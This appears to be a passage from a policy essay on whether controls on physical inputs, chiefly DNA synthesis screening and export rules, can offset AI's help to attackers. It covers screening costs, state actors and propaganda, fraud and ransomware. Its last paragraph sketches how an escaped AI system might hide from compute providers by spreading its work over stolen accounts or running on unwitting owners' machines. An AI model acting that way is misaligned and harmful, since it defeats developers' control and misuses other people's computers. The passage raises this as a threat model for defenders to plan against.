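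Screening no longer offsets AI's help to an attacker if AI improves enough. If AI raises the chance of mastering the procedure to 50%, the combined chance in the example rises to 10%. Gammack also warns that AI could redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases. This may not yet be a general problem for viruses. According to Edison and colleagues, the AI-designed viruses reported so far, which infect only bacteria, remained close enough to natural ones for screening to recognize them. Redesigned toxins may be harder to catch.

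The cost of DNA synthesis is falling, like the cost of training models. Epstein and colleagues note that lower prices left suppliers with less revenue to pay people to review suspicious orders. Cheap benchtop machines could eventually let many laboratories avoid suppliers altogether. An attacker can also obtain or modify a pathogen without starting from synthetic DNA, which is why Gronvall calls screening only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

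These controls also burden legitimate work. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an analysis for Britain that estimated DNA screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That estimate depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows well, but screening is cheap enough that even a modest benefit would justify it. The trade-off is less favorable for export rules on biological know-how. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that an American AI company may need a license before a Canadian or British expert can help test whether its model gives dangerous biological advice. A license can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish their tests in weeks. Some may therefore test with fewer experts, making them more likely to release a dangerous model by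 mistake.

On balance, Sytsma's claim is convincing for biology if governments extend screening to every buyer and keep the screening technology up to date. A control that covers only federally funded scientists will not stop an attacker who has no federal grant. Even a complete system would mostly delay attackers, and IFP presents secure DNA supply as a way to do that while defenses improve.

### When there is no such input

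The claim is much weaker for states. A government with its own virologists, pathogen collections and DNA synthesizers does not have to pass a supplier's screening. Treaties, intelligence and the threat of retaliation can still restrain it.

Some harms require almost nothing except the model. Someone flooding a country with tailored propaganda needs social media accounts, which the platforms can close but are cheap to replace. A fraudster needs a way to receive money, so banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can stop some payments. Ransomware gangs also depend on payments, but an attacker who only wants to destroy data does not. Against such attackers, the remaining defenses are secure software, good backups and delaying their access to the most capable models for as long as possible.

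An AI system that escapes its developer's control would need computers to run on, though it would not need to order DNA or collect a ransom. Companies that rent out computers could watch for unexplained use and shut it down. That would be harder if the system spread its work over many stolen accounts or ran on machines whose owners did not know it was there.
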